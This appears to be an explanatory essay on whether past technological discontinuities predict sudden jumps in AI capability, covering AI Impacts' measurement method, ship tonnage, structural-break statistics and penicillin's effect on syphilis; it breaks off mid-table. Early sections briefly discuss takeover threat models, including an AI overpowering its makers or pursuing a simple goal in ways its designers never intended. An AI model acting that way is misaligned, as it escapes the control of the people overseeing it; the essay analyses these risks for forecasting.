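# Historical technological discontinuities as evidence about sudden jumps in AI capability

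## Why look at past technologies to predict jumps in AI?

A technological discontinuity, or jump, is progress that arrives far ahead of its earlier trend. People who forecast artificial intelligence study jumps in older technologies because they disagree about the path AI will take. Some expect AI to reach and then pass human ability in many modest steps. Others expect a jump from systems of limited consequence to systems that could remake the economy or overpower their makers. Researchers can look for past jumps in the long records of progress in ships, bridges, explosives and medicines. The best-known attempt comes from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California.

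Whether AI capability jumps affects how much time people will have to prepare. Katja Grace (2015) wrote on *The AI Impacts Blog* that having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, as is a transition that lasts a week from one that lasts a decade. A sudden jump would come with little warning, while gradual improvement would let people practise on systems slightly below human level. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on a long argument between the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, developers could then test those systems and see how they respond, governments would have time to get involved, and nobody would need to get everything right in advance. But with gradual improvement, many companies and states would also shape the outcome through ordinary competition, with no one in control of it.

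A jump could also give one developer a lead that rivals cannot close. When progress is steady, a company a few months ahead has a product better by only a few months of progress. If that company alone gains decades' worth of progress at once, its rivals need decades to catch up using the old methods, unless they can copy the advance. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a large jump is arguably necessary both for "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over everyone else, and for a single deployment of AI to matter more than all others. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, but that this seemed less likely.

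Governments face the same uncertainty, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment for policymakers, calls the "evidence dilemma". Officials often have to weigh the benefits and risks of a coming advance before much evidence about it exists, and if they wait for more, a sudden leap in capability could leave society unprepared. Some companies and governments are building early-warning systems that trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears. These systems only work if the evidence comes before the danger, so a large enough jump between two rounds of testing would defeat them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but the evidence on risks from future capabilities still came from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Past technologies provide evidence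 from events that have actually happened, although those events involved other technologies, such as ships and explosives.

### Trends, base rates and reference classes

To find a jump, a researcher first needs a metric, a quantity that people track over time to measure progress. Examples include the top speed of an Atlantic crossing and the number of deaths from a disease per 100,000 people. Any one metric covers only part of what people want from a technology. Crossing speed, for example, doesn't measure the fare, which also matters to passengers.

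The trend is the metric's past path extrapolated, or extended forward, to show what to expect next. Suppose the record speed has gained one knot every ten years and is now 20 knots. Extrapolation gives 22 knots in twenty years. If a ship crosses at 30 knots next year, it has reached that speed about a century ahead of the trend, which most people would call unusual.

Many AI forecasts extrapolate from trends, such as how fast systems are improving relative to how far they have to go, or how quickly machines are replacing workers. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, observed that these indicators are valuable if existing processes continue until AI reaches human level, but much less informative if progress is abrupt. She therefore wanted to study jumps early, because their likelihood affects how much weight every other forecast deserves. It also affects what researchers should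 work on. If a jump is likely, studying how people could prepare or get a warning makes more sense than calculating when current trends will reach human level.

A trend line on its own is little help in predicting a jump in AI capability, because it assumes that the old pattern will hold. Forecasters can also look at how often trends in other technologies have broken. This frequency is a base rate, which they can use as a starting estimate. The set of past cases they treat as comparable is the reference class, and choosing it can matter more than counting the breaks within it.

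An estimate of how likely AI is to jump can depend heavily on which past technologies a forecaster compares it with. In an invented example, 5 of 50 past technologies jumped at some point, so a forecaster who knew nothing special about AI might start with a base rate of 10 per cent. But 10 of the 50 relied on a newly discovered physical effect, and 4 of the 5 jumps occurred among those 10. A forecaster who thinks AI resembles that smaller group would start at 40 per cent. Both have counted correctly but disagree about what AI is like, so more data on old technologies will not necessarily bring them to agree.

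AI Impacts first asks how likely a jump would be for a technology it knows nothing in particular about, and only then considers arguments that human-level AI is different. On this approach, a low base rate does not rule out a jump in AI, but anyone who expects one needs a specific reason, and that reason must be stronger the rarer jumps have been.

### Four patterns that people confuse

"Discontinuity", "fast" and "soon" are often used interchangeably in this debate. The forum post *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes whether progress breaks from its previous curve, how steep the curve is, and how much calendar time remains. A break in the curve can be a one-off step or a lasting change of pace.

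The table gives a made-up series for each, on an imaginary test where 100 points is human level. The top row is a steady trend for comparison.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Change in growth rate | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Fast but smooth growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
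| Short time to human level | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |

A level shift is a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. Suppose a technology's score has been rising 2 points a year, leaps 30 points to 44 in year 4, and then goes back to gaining 2 a year. On the old trend it would have reached 44 in year 18, so from year 4 on the technology stays fourteen years ahead of that trend. This is the simplest kind of discontinuity. Researchers measure a discontinuity's size by how many years of earlier progress it equals.

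When the growth rate changes, the yearly gain rises from 2 points to 6 and stays there. In year 4, the score is 20, only two years ahead of the steady trend. But if the new pace holds, the score reaches 44 in year 8, ten years early, and the lead keeps growing. Anyone who looks only for a single big step will miss this change, although over a few decades it matters more than the level shift. The two can also occur together, when a jump starts a period of faster progress.

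Fast but smooth growth is the pattern most easily mistaken for a jump. Suppose a score doubles every year, reaching 80 in year 4, below human level, and 160 in year 5, far above it. The change would feel like a leap to people living through it. Yet a forecaster who had noticed the doubling by year 3 could have predicted when the score would pass human level, because the growth rate never changed. A forecaster who expected linear growth would have been surprised every year, so whether progress looks like a jump depends heavily on which curve one takes to be the trend. AI Impacts makes the same point about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the work of improving AI. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the process would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it would look much like one if it sped up enough.

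The last row shows a slow trend that starts close to human level. It gains a steady 2 points a year and reaches human level in five years. The level shift jumps in year 4, but then returns to its old pace and takes another 28 years to get from 44 to 100. So a jump doesn't prove that human-level AI is near, and human-level AI could be close even if jumps are very rare.

Slow, smooth progress is also risky, because people may get used to each small change and fail to notice how far things have gone.

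### Arrival and aftermath

Writers on AI often use the term "hard takeoff" without making clear whether they mean a jump to human-level AI or a runaway increase in capabilities after it. Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) names these two ideas separately. Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that AI development will consist mostly of inconsequential systems, followed by a sudden jump to extremely capable ones. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes this as a discontinuity to AGI, as opposed to one from it. Explosive aftermath is the hypothesis that capabilities will increase very rapidly once human-level AI exists.

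Sudden emergence and rapid progress afterward can each happen without the other. On the imaginary test, scores might jump from 44 to 100 and then rise slowly to 102 and 104. Or they might climb by 2 points a year to 100 and then, with the new systems doing the research, rise to 150, 400 and 2,000.

Two years earlier, Garfinkel (2018) had approached the issue through the literature on AI accidents in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* In the standard disaster story he described, a single system makes a massive jump in a short period and becomes far more capable than any other system or any person. Its designers give it a simple goal, which it pursues single-handedly in ways they never intended. Garfinkel thought it unclear whether we should expect such jumps, and referred his audience to Grace and Christiano for reasons to doubt them. If progress is smooth, other systems will be nearly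 as capable as the first dangerous one, so the story would have to change, though the outcome could still be bad.

Past technologies are evidence mainly about sudden emergence, because in both history and AI one wants to know how often a metric jumps away from its earlier trend. An explosive aftermath depends on a technology that does the work of its own inventors, and bridges and ships do not design their successors. History does contain many weaker feedback loops, and AI Impacts argues that few of them have moved fast enough and far enough to dominate events, which it counts against the explosion argument. That is a real consideration, but it concerns how growth feeds on itself, and a survey of jumps does not test it. Someone could accept that no past technology ever jumped and still expect an explosion after human-level AI.

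If AI arrives gradually, systems somewhat below human level will already be speeding up research, so the acceleration should begin earlier and build gradually. Evidence against sudden emergence is therefore indirect evidence about how explosive progress would start, though not about whether it would occur.

### How the AI Impacts project began

Grace and Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in comparing philanthropic causes through structured arguments, which they turned towards AI risk when they saw how little anyone had researched or documented the relevant considerations. The group is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In January 2015, after a targeted donation, MIRI announced a sturdier site in *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015).

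Grace planned to break large questions into small ones. To learn whether AI would pass human level in a spurt, she asked whether AI software often jumps, when technologies in general do, and why explosives did when nuclear weapons appeared. She published a first list of abrupt advances that same month, having checked each one only quickly. She hoped the list would show what fast progress looks like and when it tends to happen, perhaps after a great intellectual insight, the discovery of a new natural phenomenon, or a large upfront investment.

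In August, Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, offered roughly $50 to $500 on behalf of AI Impacts for each further good example of abrupt progress. The scheme was an experiment in research method, and a second bounty covered cases of people who acted to avert a risk decades ahead. Entrants only had to email a paragraph, with sources, in the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B". The best entries would show more than twenty times the normal annual progress, in under a year, on a metric covering a broad class of things. Rapid adoption of a whole category of software, for example, counted for much more than rapid adoption of one version of a program. The group already knew of two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and guessed it would pay about $500 for another as good as the first. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*,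 described the offer in *Discover* magazine and reported that Elon Musk funded the project through a grant programme whose recipients the Future of Life Institute chose. The bounty closed in November 2016.

The full study is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a web page first published in February 2015 and last substantially updated in April 2020. Its primary authors, Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted a baseline for AI that they could adjust using evidence about AI itself. They also wanted to know whether anything predicts where jumps occur, for example whether fields that depend on new concepts jump more often than others. They drew candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, and included inventions with a reputation for changing everything, such as penicillin and Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each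 candidate, they looked for a metric it might have moved and for historical data on that metric.

A search of this kind, with or without cash prizes, finds technologies that somebody already suspected of jumping. It is useful for collecting examples of jumps but gives a poor estimate of how common they are, because people don't submit trends that progressed smoothly. AI Impacts therefore treats its count as, at most, a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

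## What counts as a discontinuity, and how is it measured?

AI Impacts counts a discontinuity when a single development puts a metric at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Calculating the number of years from past records requires several decisions, some of which change the result a great deal. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the rules as of December 2019, when the group tried to make its case studies consistent after several people had worked on them over at least four years.

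### Choosing the metric

The performance of a cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, can be measured in many ways, such as how much cotton it cleans per minute in a laboratory, how much each worker cleans in a day, what a dollar's worth of clean cotton costs to produce, or how many workers get hurt. A new design might improve sharply on one of these metrics and barely change the others. AI Impacts often chose its metric based on the available data. It had collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, and had not finished investigating about fifty of them.

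*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) leaves out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons. Some are too far from what people care about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Near-copies of a metric are a subtler problem. If the power of explosives per gram jumps, so does power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb, and a researcher could invent endless ratios like this. For this reason, Grace considers the number of events that caused jumps more interesting than the number of jumps.

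When sources are vague, AI Impacts enters the highest figure it is confident was reached and the latest possible date. It enters a record somewhere between 10 and 12 as 10, and dates an advance made between 2010 and 2015 to 2015. Both choices make the jump at that point look smaller, although understating one record makes the next jump look bigger.

### Turning progress into years

AI Impacts judges a new data point using only the data that came before it. There must be at least two earlier points, because one point can't show a trend. The researcher decides by eye whether the metric was growing linearly, by the same amount each year, or exponentially, by the same percentage each year, and doesn't usually look for other curves that might fit better. A trend that isn't bending upwards is treated as linear, and when the shape is unclear, AI Impacts leans towards exponential.

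Call the point where the current trend starts "first", the most recent point before the new one "last", and the new point "new". For a linear trend, the yearly rate r and the size of the jump are:

r = (last − first) ÷ (years from first to last)

jump = (new − last) ÷ r − (years from last to new)

For an exponential trend the same steps use natural logarithms (ln), which turn equal percentage gains into equal amounts:

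g = ln(last ÷ first) ÷ (years from first to last)

jump = ln(new ÷ last) ÷ g − (years from last to new)

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years, a moderate discontinuity just short of the 100 years that would make it large.

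Suppose another metric rises from 55.4 to 100 over twenty years and reaches 200 five years later. On an exponential trend, it had been growing by about 3 per cent a year (ln(100 ÷ 55.4) ÷ 20 = 0.0295), so doubling from 100 to 200 should have taken 23.5 years. It took five, so the jump is about 18 years. On a linear trend, the metric had been gaining 2.23 units a year, so the next 100 units should have taken almost 45 years, and the jump is about 40 years.

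The same three numbers therefore give a jump more than twice as large if the researcher draws a straight line instead of an exponential curve. Both jumps count as moderate here. If the last point had been 340 instead of 200, however, the linear jump would be 103 years and the exponential one 36, so the choice of curve would determine whether the jump counted as large. The two earlier points can't show which curve is right, because both curves pass exactly through them. Even a reading from the middle of the period might not help. In year 10 the straight line is at 77.7 and the exponential at 74.4, and old records are often too inaccurate to distinguish the two.

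For a rising metric, the linear jump is always at least as big as the exponential one if both are calculated from the same points. AI Impacts' preference for exponential growth in doubtful cases therefore makes jumps harder to find. For a falling metric, such as a price or a death rate, the exponential jump is the bigger one. A falling straight line also eventually reaches zero, which limits how far ahead of it anything can get. If a price has dropped by a dollar a year to $20, even a price of zero would be only twenty years ahead of the trend.

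### Rules that affect the result

AI Impacts calculates the past rate of progress from only the first and last points of a trend, instead of fitting a line to all of them. This is easy to calculate and check, but one bad reading at either end can shift the answer. If the metric in the worked example had really started at 50 instead of 55.4, the exponential jump would be 15 years instead of 18.

The researcher can also restart a trend when progress speeds up. AI Impacts does this only after two fast steps in a row, so the new trend first applies to the third step. Suppose the example metric doubles again to 400 five years after reaching 200, and then to 800 five years after that. The researcher measures the step to 400 against average growth since the first point. That average includes the earlier jump, so the step comes out only about 8 years ahead, which is too small to count. By the time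 the metric reaches 800, the trend is a doubling every five years, and the new point lies exactly on it. A lasting change in growth rate therefore shows up as one discontinuity followed by what looks like ordinary progress.

A sharp change in the rate of progress sometimes does not register as a discontinuity. The land speed record rose by about 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars arrived, and by 164 afterwards. But the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the trend set by the average rate since records began. When AI Impacts divided the history into several straight-line trends, it found four jumps of between 12 and 25 years. Grace thought that, on either reading, the more basic event was a very distinct change in the rate of progress.

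Progress that only returns a metric to its earlier trend doesn't count either. Suppose a metric gains 2 units a year, stalls at 600 for a century, and then jumps to 800. The jump equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. People who had lived through the stall would probably still have found the jump abrupt. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find progress beyond the old trend, but it makes the method a poor guide to how surprised people were at the time.

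Finally, a researcher decides whether the jump is robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. This judgement is needed because the calculation can give a large number of years even when the earlier trend is unclear. Grace made these judgements, and she required a bigger jump where the trend was noisy, short or inconsistent. For example, the data on books and manuscripts produced in Europe have one point every fifty or a hundred years, so she didn't find it very surprising that a point sometimes landed a century ahead of the best guess. She also accepted the jump in building height from the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, but not the one from the Meidum pyramid soon afterwards, which looked just as dramatic, because the trend after Djoser was unclear.

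This last step has no formula, and another researcher might draw the line elsewhere. Grace expected more checking to change many details, but she would have been surprised if her list of ten large, robust events gained or lost more than three.

### Ship size and the choice of curve

The SS Great Eastern, a giant passenger steamer launched in 1858, shows how much the choice of curve can matter with real data. Nobody had a long series for the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. This seems reasonable because the RMS Persia, the largest ship in the world three years earlier, was only about 4 per cent bigger than the navy's largest, so the trend for all ships can't have been much steeper.

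The navy's record grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43 per cent a year. (These are tons by "builder's old measurement", a formula that estimates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width.) The Great Eastern was 22,990 tons, nearly six times the navy's record. At the old growth rate, that increase would have taken 419 years. It took three, so the jump is 416 years. AI Impacts repeated the calculation with displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, and got 407 years.

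But the navy's ships had been growing by a rising percentage, and a hyperbola fits them better than steady percentage growth does. A hyperbola rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a particular date. Here, one divided by the cube of the tonnage had been falling in a roughly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by displacement. The table compares it with some of the navy's record-breaking ships.

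| Ship | Year | Tonnage | Years ahead of a linear or exponential trend | Years ahead of a hyperbolic trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ville de Paris | 1795 | 2,351 | 31 | 7 |
| Hibernia | 1804 | 2,530 | 25 | 3 |
| Queen | 1839 | 3,104 | 41 | 8 |
| Duke of Wellington | 1852 | 3,759 | 41 | −1 |
| Great Eastern (civilian) | 1858 | 22,990 | 416 | 11 |
| Warrior | 1860 | 6,039 | 77 | under 10 |

The navy's ships made eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress in tonnage and six in displacement when measured against the usual trends, but none when measured against a hyperbolic trend.

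Most of the figures in the table's last column are good evidence that the hyperbola described these warships better. The Duke of Wellington, for instance, goes from 41 years early to one year late. The figure for the Great Eastern means much less. The hyperbola reaches infinity in 1869, so no ship from 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it, whatever its size.

The hyperbola would also have made poor forecasts. If someone had fitted it in 1682, it would have predicted infinitely large ships by about 1774. A fit in 1765 would have moved that date to the late 1830s. The curve fits well partly because AI Impacts chose it after seeing the data. Forecasters can reduce this problem by fitting several curves to the early part of a series and comparing how well each predicts the rest, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does for AI. Grace kept the Great Eastern on her list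 of robust jumps, but said she was unsure what to make of such an absurdly large ship appearing just before the trend went to infinity.

In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used the ship's length, 211 metres, and put the jump at about 40 years, noting that other ships took 41 years to pass the Great Eastern. This measures how long the lead lasted, which one can only know afterwards. It gives a similar answer for size, since no ship exceeded the Great Eastern's gross tonnage until 1901. The 416 years measure how far the ship was ahead of what people could have extrapolated in 1858. The two figures differ by a factor of ten mostly because ships grew much faster in the following decades than in the previous two centuries.

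### Testing for a structural break

Economists have a similar problem with series such as inflation and output, and have developed statistical tests for a structural break, a date at which the relationship behind a series changes. The simplest is the Chow test from 1960, which requires the researcher to choose the date. For a trend, the researcher fits one line to the whole series and then separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is bigger than chance would produce. In the Stata manual's notation, the coefficients are β before the break and β + δ after it, and the test's starting assumption is that δ is zero.

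The date tested for a break has to come from outside the data, such as the year an invention went on sale. A researcher who picks the most dramatic-looking year from a graph will find "breaks" in ordinary noise, because the test's usual thresholds assume the date was chosen without looking at the data. Even when the date is chosen in advance, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

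When the date of a possible break is unknown, researchers can calculate the test statistic for every possible date and compare the largest value with the largest they would expect from chance alone. This sets a stricter threshold than testing a date chosen in advance. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) applies both tests to weekly figures for deaths and cases, first specifying two break dates in 2020 and 2021 and then leaving the dates open. It calls the stricter thresholds for unknown dates more "honest".

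Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach in 1998 to series with several breaks at unknown dates. Casini and Perron describe the method in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018). A computer tries every permitted way of cutting the series into segments, fits each segment separately, and keeps the cuts that leave the smallest total squared error. To decide how many cuts to allow, the researcher tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on until an extra break no longer improves the fit significantly. Boldea and Hall advise a 1 per cent threshold for each of up to five tests, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent. Casini and Perron caution that the sequence can stop too early, for instance when a trend changes and later reverts. They therefore recommend first testing no breaks against any number up to a chosen maximum.

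An information criterion is another way to choose the number of breaks. Each extra break reduces the error, even in a series that never changed, so the criterion adds a penalty for every break and the researcher picks the number with the lowest total. Boldea and Hall report that, in simulations, an early version did worse than step-by-step testing, while a later version did better when the errors in neighbouring years were related. The later version's penalty is three times as large for locating a break as for estimating an ordinary coefficient. Boldea and Hall were surprised that researchers don't use it more.

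Structural-break tests are good at detecting changes in growth rate that the years-of-progress method can miss, such as the one in land speed. Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001) applied them to productivity in American durable-goods manufacturing, where economists care more about when the pace of growth changed than about any one remarkable year. The tests also have a known rate of false alarms, unlike Grace's judgements of robustness.

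Structural break tests need plenty of data on both sides of a break. Researchers usually require each segment to contain at least 15 per cent of the series, which means three points in a series of twenty. The tests therefore can't flag the newest point, which is often the one people want to know about. Casini and Perron note that versions without this restriction usually perform poorly in small samples. The AI Impacts formula can measure a record as soon as someone sets it, provided there are two earlier ones. It also measures the jump in years, whereas a statistically significant break can put a technology only a few months ahead.

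### Progress as a random walk

Both approaches so far treat progress as a line with some noise around it, so an unusual year has no lasting effect. In a random walk with drift, each year's change is an average change plus a random shock, and later years build on the result, so a lucky year leaves the technology permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A few lucky years in a row can look just like a break in the trend, so economists have to distinguish the two carefully.

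Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on cost data for 66 technologies, mostly chemicals but also computer hardware, energy sources and household goods. They kept the 53 whose costs were falling by a statistically significant amount. They then forecast future costs from each possible year in the record, using only the previous six years of data. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than twenty years ahead.

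They took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the six-year window and assumed that it would continue. That average depends only on the first and last points, so it is the same calculation that AI Impacts uses for an exponential trend. In a random walk, this is a sensible way to estimate the rate, because the last value already includes all the shocks in between.

What the model adds is an estimate of how wrong the forecast will probably be. If m is the number of yearly changes used to make the forecast and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

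(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

measured in units of the technology's own squared year-to-year volatility. The τ comes from new shocks piling up, and the τ² ÷ m from having estimated the average change with few data. With m at 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times the yearly volatility one year ahead and nearly 8 times ten years ahead.

The real errors grew with time in roughly this way, but they were bigger. To match them at all twenty horizons, Farmer and Lafond had to let part of each shock carry over into the next year's change. They chose the strength of the carry-over to fit those same errors, so some of the match is built in, but a single value might not have worked for all 53 technologies and twenty horizons. Their data did contain breaks in trend, but they judged that these were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting.

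In their table of technologies, the costs of American milk and primary aluminium both fell by about 2 per cent a year, so a ten-year jump in either would be a cut of about a fifth beyond the expected change. Milk's yearly changes typically differed from their average by about 2 percentage points, and aluminium's by about 8. A ten-year jump in a single year would therefore be about ten times the usual variation for milk, but only two and a half times for aluminium. The random walk model quantifies this difference, whereas AI Impacts' formula gives both jumps the same score and researchers have to notice the difference themselves.

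Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity also depends on how fast the technology was already improving. Ten years of progress amounted to a factor of about 150 in transistor costs, but only 18 per cent for milk. A ten-year jump therefore takes an enormous advance in a fast-improving technology, while a modest one might be enough in a slow-improving technology. As a result, measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look rarer in fast-moving fields, even where a smaller jump would change people's lives.

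Forecasters can predict a technology's cost from its trend over time or, since costs tend to fall with experience, from its trend over the total amount produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size. When a technology got ahead of its trend over time, it generally got ahead of its trend over production too.

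The random walk model gives very little probability to the most extreme cases in the AI Impacts collection. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its power. A random walk fitted to the earlier centuries would have given a jump that large practically no chance. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that very large errors happened more often than their model allowed, but they looked only at costs, mostly of industrial products over a few decades. They also used yearly figures, while the oldest records of ships and buildings can be decades or centuries apart.

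## Was penicillin a sudden jump?

In the 1930s doctors had few ways to stop bacterial infections, but by the late 1940s they could clear up many of them within days. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) used syphilis to test whether penicillin caused a sudden jump, and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in American deaths from the disease or in the number of cases. The group looked only briefly at how well the drug worked and how much easier it was on patients, where a jump is more likely.

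The study grew out of a blog post, *Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015), which narrowed the question to one disease to make the work easier. Grace wrote that her only conscious reason for picking syphilis was that penicillin cures it. The choice matters because doctors already had a drug that worked against syphilis, and penicillin might look quite different against an infection that had no treatment.

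### From mercury to penicillin

Syphilis is a sexually transmitted bacterial infection that begins with a sore, can lie dormant for years, and may eventually damage the heart and brain. Estimates of the share of untreated patients it kills range from 8 to 58 per cent. For centuries doctors treated it with mercury, which they rubbed into the skin, had patients inhale as fumes or, later, injected. Treatment typically lasted years and could cause nerve damage, kidney failure and tooth loss. Many patients died of mercury poisoning, and many physicians doubted that the treatment worked.

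In 1910 the German scientist Paul Ehrlich introduced salvarsan, an arsenic compound known as the "magic bullet". After trying it in 80 cases, the physician Wilhelm Wechselmann told the Berlin Medical Society that no known drug came close to its speed and thoroughness, according to the James Lind Library's *Paul Ehrlich and studies of the effects of dyes on infectious organisms*. Grace and AI Impacts also cite Ehrlich's Nobel Prize as a sign of how big an advance salvarsan was. But he won it in 1908, before he introduced the drug, so the prize isn't evidence either way.

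Salvarsan was unstable in air, could poison the patient, and worked only over a long course. Doctors later combined it, or a closely related drug, with injections of the metal bismuth. *Cooperative Clinical Studies of the Treatment of Syphilis in the United States* recommended twenty to thirty injections of arsphenamine, salvarsan's generic name, plus bismuth, with metal treatment continuing for a year after all symptoms had gone. A patient might have to visit a doctor weekly for a year or more, and Parascandola, in *John Mahoney and the Introduction of Penicillin to Treat Syphilis*, finds it unsurprising that many gave up. By the early 1940s some doctors had shortened the course of arsenic drugs to between five days and several weeks, using a drip or many injections. The shorter course needed careful monitoring and carried a higher risk of bad reactions.

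Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but more than a decade passed before anyone purified it and gave it to patients (Gaynes 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). Howard Florey's group at Oxford treated its first patient, a policeman, in February 1941. Two years later John Mahoney, who ran a US Public Health Service laboratory on Staten Island, received a supply for gonorrhoea research and set some aside for syphilis. The drug had no effect on syphilis bacteria outside the body, but it worked so well in infected rabbits that he quickly began treating people.

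In June 1943 Mahoney and two colleagues began giving four patients six injections of penicillin a day for eight days, and the blood changes that usually accompany early syphilis disappeared. The microbiologist Gladys Hobby, who heard Mahoney present the results that October, recalled that nobody had expected an antibacterial drug to act on the kind of organism that causes syphilis. The US Army adopted penicillin as its routine treatment for the disease on 26 June 1944, about a year after the first injections.

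### Cases and deaths

In the data AI Impacts took from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reported syphilis cases in the United States fell by around 80 per cent over fifteen years, or roughly 10 per cent a year. The largest single change, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress at the previous rate.

That four-year figure rests on very little data. The series covers only three years before mass production of penicillin, 1941 to 1943, and cases rose in the last of them. AI Impacts also acknowledged that penicillin might already have affected the 1943 count, in which case there is no earlier trend. Its better argument is that none of the yearly falls after penicillin was larger than the 1943 rise, so any abrupt drop the drug caused was probably small compared with the usual variation.

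AI Impacts could not find figures from before 1941, but CDC's *Basic Statistics on the Venereal Disease Problem in the United States* (1969) includes national syphilis cases and rates for 1919 to 1940. A researcher could compare the 1940s with these two decades of earlier data.

A longer series would still count only detected infections. In 1938 the Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, launched a national campaign of public education, blood tests, treatment and clinics, and Congress passed a law giving states federal money for such programmes. More testing finds more infections, so the count could rise even as the disease became less common.

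The war also complicates the count. CDC's *Cases of sexually transmitted diseases reported by state health departments* gives rates per 100,000 civilians, but soldiers were among the first to get penicillin routinely. By September 1944 the clinics in the national penicillin trial had reported on 1,418 patients with early syphilis, while states were reporting hundreds of thousands of cases a year. Penicillin probably had little to do with the fall in 1944, so that year's four-year deviation is a poor measure of the drug's effect.

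The record for deaths is much longer. Grace put the fall at 98 per cent, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity between 1916 and 2015. The largest deviation, equal to five years of progress, came around 1940, when American firms had made almost no penicillin. The first patient to receive the US-made drug, in March 1942, used half the country's supply, and in June there was enough for ten people.

The fastest progress against syphilis deaths came before penicillin, which usually gets the credit. AI Impacts found this strange and thought it might have misunderstood something. The only other cause it knew of was Parran's campaign, which could have saved lives by getting more people through the arsenic treatment. It also found a claim that the bacterium had grown less virulent over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but had no reason to think this happened especially in the 1940s.

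Before 1933, the federal figures covered only the states that registered deaths, so the population used to calculate the death rate changed as more states joined. That could distort the earlier trend, but it can't explain what happened in 1940.

Even perfect death records would be a poor way to date penicillin's arrival, because syphilis often does its worst damage many years after infection. If doctors had cured every new infection from 1944 onwards, some people whose organs were already damaged by infections from the 1920s and 1930s would still have died of the disease in 1950. The death rate would have fallen gradually however good the drug was. A sharp fall in deaths would have been strong evidence of a jump, but a gradual fall is little evidence for or against a sudden improvement in treatment.

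### How many patients did each treatment cure?

A more direct test compares the drugs themselves. In *Treatment of Early Venereal Syphilis with Antibiotics* (1962), the physician R. R. Willcox reported cure rates above 90 per cent for patients who finished the arsenic and bismuth course. Of patients given early penicillin, 85 per cent had negative blood tests after eleven months. AI Impacts concluded from these two figures that penicillin was probably not a discontinuity in effectiveness, since it wasn't clearly better than the old treatment.

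The 85 per cent figure favours penicillin because it covers only the period before May 1944. Willcox added that the rate then fell to 60 per cent. AI Impacts quotes the lower figure in its notes but leaves it out of the comparison.

Neither penicillin figure measures quite the same thing as the 90 per cent for arsenic. A negative blood test after eleven months does not prove a cure. Time magazine explained that in the early days of arsenic, a few treatments often healed the sore and turned the blood test negative, yet some of these patients developed late syphilis about ten years later. Time also reported that doctors usually liked to wait ten years before declaring a patient cured, but Mahoney's team pronounced its first four patients cured after six. The arsenic figure leaves out everyone who quit, including people who stopped because the drug was poisoning them, and these patients might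 have done worse than those who carried on.

How many patients quit treatment matters more. Willcox cited a finding that perhaps only a quarter of patients received the minimum curative dose of arsenic and bismuth, whereas nearly all could receive it with penicillin. The table estimates the share of all patients starting a treatment who are cured by multiplying the share who complete it by the cure rate among them. This calculation treats "nearly all" as 100 per cent and assumes that nobody who quit was cured.

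| Treatment | Share completing | Cure rate among those who complete | Share of all starters cured |
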